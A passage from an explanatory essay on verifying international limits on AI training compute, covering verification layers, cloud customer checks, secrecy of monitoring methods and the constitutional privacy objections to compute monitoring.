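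Informants need protection because an employer or government may punish them. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so an employer can't easily stop someone from reporting a violation. Staff could also read some of what their employer told the inspectors and point out anything false.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which still needs House approval, would give some of this protection to people who report export violations. According to Mangalorean, BIS would have to set up a secure reporting website within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported a violation. The bill's rewards could encourage speculative accusations, though it would pay only for original information that leads to successful enforcement.

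### Six layers of verification for AI

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas in a plan to check how countries use thousands of AI chips over several months. Each of its six "layers" could eventually provide evidence of compliance largely independently of the others.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they calculate | Related features, but no complete system | Attackers have broken similar features |
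| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | Proposal | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors show whether declared work explains what the chips did | Sensors exist, but the full method doesn't | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Programmes in other fields | A small, loyal group may keep its secret |
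| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Established practice in other fields | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Already in use by governments | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Inspectors could use the physical sensors to account for how the chips are used. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and the operator declares work that needs 8 million. Inspectors can check the declaration by repeating random parts of that work on a secure computer, but they still have to account for the other 2 million chip-hours. At half their rated speed, the chips could do about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours, more than three times the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's treaty. To rule out a run at that limit, inspectors would have to account for all but about 5% of the total chip-hours.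 A higher limit would be much easier to verify with imprecise sensors.

Extra layers of enforcement help only if they cover every way to cheat. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must establish four things: that operators describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in the first three cases but only 10% in the last, a sensible evader would build a hidden data centre, and better sensors at declared sites would do little to prevent it.

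The layers that depend on people could start soonest. The technical ones need years of research, and security features in chips may be the hardest to get right because engineers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices partly avoid this problem because technicians could attach some of them to existing chips.

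### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so they can check who is using it, much as banks verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the reports would include the customer's name, address, payment details and IP address. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal, and Lu still describes the rule as a draft.

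American export controls now include some customer checks, such as the ownership checks in the remote-access rule, but these do little if nobody enforces them. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House has called for the government to enforce a Biden-era export control meant to make chipmakers check their customers properly.

Customer checks are cheap because providers already need names and payment details for billing. They work less well against customers who use false identities or divide their work among several providers that don't combine their records. Strict rules could also lead providers to reject all customers from some countries because turning them away is cheaper than investigating them.

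### Secrecy about methods

If a monitor keeps its methods secret, evaders learn more slowly, but mistakes are harder to correct. A company that loses its licence because of a secret test can't show that the test was wrong, and the public can't judge whether the monitor is effective or treats people fairly. Outside experts can find errors only if they know enough about the method. Seismologists, for example, showed that American officials had misjudged the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

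Secrecy is a particular problem between rival states. A government won't want foreign devices in its data centres if it can't find out what they do, because they could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore propose simple, open designs that both sides can examine. Each side could take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they match the design. But open designs would also help a government that wanted to cheat, especially if the system went into use before anyone had tested it thoroughly.

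Random inspection avoids some of this conflict. In the inspection game, the licence holder complies even though it knows the chance of a visit is 25%. The inspectorate can publish the rules, the odds and the method of selection, as long as it keeps the next date secret. Afterwards, an independent body can check that the inspectors chose at random and didn't single out a political opponent.

Other methods stop working once evaders know about them. The FBI could not have kept reading traffickers' messages if it had announced that it owned ANOM. Protecting an informant's identity or a source of intelligence can also require lasting secrecy, as the IAEA found. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors publish some methods for outside experts to test and keep others confidential, so that evaders have to worry about both. Judges or reviewers with security clearance could examine the confidential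 methods, which is better than no scrutiny, but the accused still can't answer evidence they never see.

### The civil-liberties objection

Monitoring AI computing can expose private data as well as prohibited projects. Companies train models on medical and financial records, and the models may be trade secrets. Lu argues that some forms of monitoring would violate the US Constitution.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let cloud customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider can't read it. Lu argues that these customers can reasonably expect privacy even though the data sits on someone else's computers. The amendment doesn't normally apply to searches by private companies. But if a law made a provider inspect customers' data for the government, courts might treat the provider as the government's agent.

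Records of how much computing a customer uses probably have less protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat these records similarly.

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as how long a training run lasted. Lu thinks courts would be more suspicious of a rule that made providers judge whether a model could be dangerous. She also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never settled the question.

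Lu makes a strong case against a general power to read customers' data, but a much weaker one against reports of basic usage. Lu is also predicting how courts will rule on questions they have not yet decided. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, for example, has argued that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. And the US Constitution would not stop another government from using the same monitoring system to watch its critics.

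Limiting reports to basic usage would protect privacy but give regulators less information. Two customers might use the same amount of computing, one to design medicines and the other to prepare cyberattacks. Lu acknowledges this trade-off between what regulators can easily measure and what they most need to know.

Privacy-preserving checks could ease the trade-off. One approach, called confidential computing, runs a test in a protected part of a chip. The customer supplies encrypted data, the regulator supplies the test, and only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail." Both sides can examine the program that controls this process beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic. Lu also recommends such tools, including chips that report how much computing a customer used without revealing the data.

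These checks reduce intrusion but don't remove the need for trust. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined government. A customer who fails a secret test may not learn why, although publishing the test would make it easier to cheat. Whoever controls chips that can block prohibited work could also block lawful work. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to agree before any work is blocked, and that monitoring should cover only very large computing projects.

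Protecting privacy can also help keep an activity in view. Suppose the licence inspections in the worked example expose trade secrets that each applicant values at 20. The licence then costs 45 instead of 25, while hiding still costs 40. Nobody applies, and 600 people act in hiding, as they did after the original crackdown. If the monitor can check the same conditions without exposing the secrets, the licence costs 25 again and all 750 people have a reason to apply.
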